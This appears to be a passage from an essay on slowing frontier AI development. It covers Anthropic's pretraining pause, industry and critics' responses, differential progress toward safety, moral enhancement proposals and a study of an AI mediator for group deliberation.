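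Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democracies then negotiate with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had committed on its own only to the first, which lets outsiders examine its work but doesn't require it to slow down. Still, the evaluators could publish unfavourable findings without the company's editorial control. Rivals who agreed to slow down together could break competition law, so Amodei wanted the government to grant an exemption.

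The benefit of a delay depends on how fast safety research reduces the danger. Suppose the next generation of models carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster if companies build it now, and safety research halves that risk every two years. A two-year delay would lower the risk to 5 per cent and a one-year delay to about 7 per cent, but a six-week delay would lower it only to 9.6 per cent. A delay doesn't help if a careless rival builds the same thing in the meantime.

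Industry leaders responded unusually warmly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to slowing down. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also disagreed that the industry should slow down, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Nvidia sells the chips for new models, so it would lose orders in a slowdown.

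Supporters of a slowdown have interests too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Before the essay appeared, David Sacks, then an adviser to Trump, had already accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, and that their influence shrinks when the public is paying attention. These interests are a good reason to let someone other than the leading company set the rules, though they don't show whether the danger is real.

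### Pauses and promises since October

The US government has so far relied on voluntary safety commitments. Six American companies signed a White House accord of these commitments on 29 September, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #83* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has met its commitments, but they don't make the commitments easier to enforce.

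On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed *pretraining*, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its parameters from theft, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety and security work. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the delay.

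The software blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or could check the new one. Anthropic also decides when its own safety work is good enough. The blog accepted that something was postponed, because Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule. Embedded evaluators could answer part of this criticism by publicly confirming such dates.

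In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay, Amodei also asked for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and limit the pace of the most capable models. According to UA.News, he suggests an initial waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to build the next one. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

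OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing a limit on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could move to the next level only after proving its safeguards were good enough. They suggested measuring ability partly by how well a model predicts text, but Pachocki conceded that labs calculate this differently. The proposal included no consequences for a company that broke the limit.

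In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi makes a more basic criticism. Anthropic tries to lead the field so that others will copy its safety practices, but its lead also pushes them to build dangerous systems faster. He thinks Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, which would mean that its lead does more harm than good. Amodei accepts that the lead speeds up the field, so the two disagree mainly about how much good Anthropic's example does.

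Limits can also concentrate power. Amodei wants the law to cover only companies at or near the frontier. This would spare small firms, but if compliance is expensive, it would also make it harder for them to become large. A rule that delayed the release of models but not their training would leave a company alone with its strongest system for months, which is one of the dangers *AI-Enabled Coups* describes. A limit on training would not prolong this exclusive access. A regulator with the power to ban models could also abuse that power, for instance by sparing companies that pleased the government.

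### Putting protection first

Some people would rather change the order of discoveries than slow them all. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) discusses this idea, which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had proposed for AI. *Differential intellectual progress* means putting work that reduces risk ahead of work that increases it. For AI, safety research would have to outpace capability research. A slowdown also addresses safety's lag behind capability, but this approach tries to speed up the safety research.

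Suppose scientists invent a dangerous tool in year 10 and a defence against it in year 15, and each year in between carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster. The total risk is about 4.9 per cent. If they invent the defence first, the risk is zero and they give up no knowledge.

The same example shows that slowing everything can increase the risk. At half speed, the tool arrives in year 20 and the defence in year 30, and the risk over the ten years between them rises to 9.6 per cent. But if the defence instead consists of laws and habits that take 15 years to develop however fast scientists work, half speed removes the danger, because the defence arrives five years before the tool. Double speed then raises the risk to 9.6 per cent. The case for a general slowdown therefore depends heavily on whether protection comes from technology or from the passage of time.

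The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that time matters a great deal. It imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they came close to building general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved less than they did over the following centuries, so people would have made worse decisions. But the Center acknowledges that economic growth may encourage trade, democracy and peace, and that waiting could bring a new cold war. It leaves open whether growth helps or hurts overall.

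Protective work is also hard to tell from dangerous work. Better forecasting could help a government foresee disasters and its army plan attacks. General education advances technology as well as wisdom. And if only thoughtful people slow down, others may develop the technology first.

Anthropic now applies a small version of the idea. UA.News reports that after the company trains a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using the model for research on making models more capable, though work on safety, alignment and security may go ahead. This gives that work a short head start, but as Tech Trenches notes, the company itself decides what counts as safety work. A better test of a model's flaws, for example, might count as safety work and still show engineers how to make the model more capable. Nobody has yet published evidence that the rule changes how fast either kind of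 work advances.

### Improving human judgement

The remaining remedy addresses the first premise, that people are flawed. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that human moral psychology evolved for life in small groups with simple tools. People care most about those near them and the near future, and they feel more responsible for harm they cause than harm they fail to prevent. It is also easier to do great harm than great good, since one person with a bomb can kill far more people than one person can usually save.

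They conclude that making people cleverer without making them more moral could be dangerous, because it would bring destructive powers sooner. They want scientists to look for safe ways to strengthen altruism and a sense of justice, including drugs or genetic methods if education isn't enough. They don't claim that such methods exist. Some experiments with the hormone oxytocin, for instance, have found that it increases trust and generosity mainly towards members of one's own group, which could worsen conflicts between groups.

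The philosopher John Harris replied that a person who cannot choose to do wrong deserves no credit for doing right, and that people need the "freedom to fall". He also thought many moral failings, such as racism, come partly from false beliefs, which reason and education can correct. Persson and Savulescu answered that strengthening people's sympathy doesn't take away their freedom, since kind people are no less free than cruel ones. Their answer seems right for a modest change in motives, but not for a treatment that made some choices impossible.

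A practical objection, which is harder to answer, is that the danger often comes from a few people, who are the least likely to accept treatment. Suppose a perfect treatment removes any wish to do harm. If 90 per cent of the public take it but only 20 per cent of 1,000 potential attackers do, 800 attackers remain. A government could make the treatment compulsory, but someone would then have to decide which motives need correcting. Russell predicted that governments with a similar power, to sterilise people they considered unfit to be parents, would probably come to use it on their opponents.

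Better discussion may improve people's judgement without changing their nature. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator in experiments with 5,734 participants in Britain. Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. The AI drafted a statement meant to express what they had in common, then revised it in response to their criticism. Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and their views often moved closer together.

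The human mediators were other participants rather than trained professionals, so the comparison was not very demanding. The trial also measured agreement, and a group can agree on something false. But its successful statements took account of minority objections as well as the majority's view, which is encouraging because a dissenter is sometimes the one who noticed the mistake.

A mediator used by millions of people would itself have great influence. Small choices about which objections to include could tilt many groups in the same direction without any member noticing. Groups could guard against this by having members write down their views first, as they did in the trial, and by letting people compare the finished statement with those views. Those who disagreed could then say so in public.
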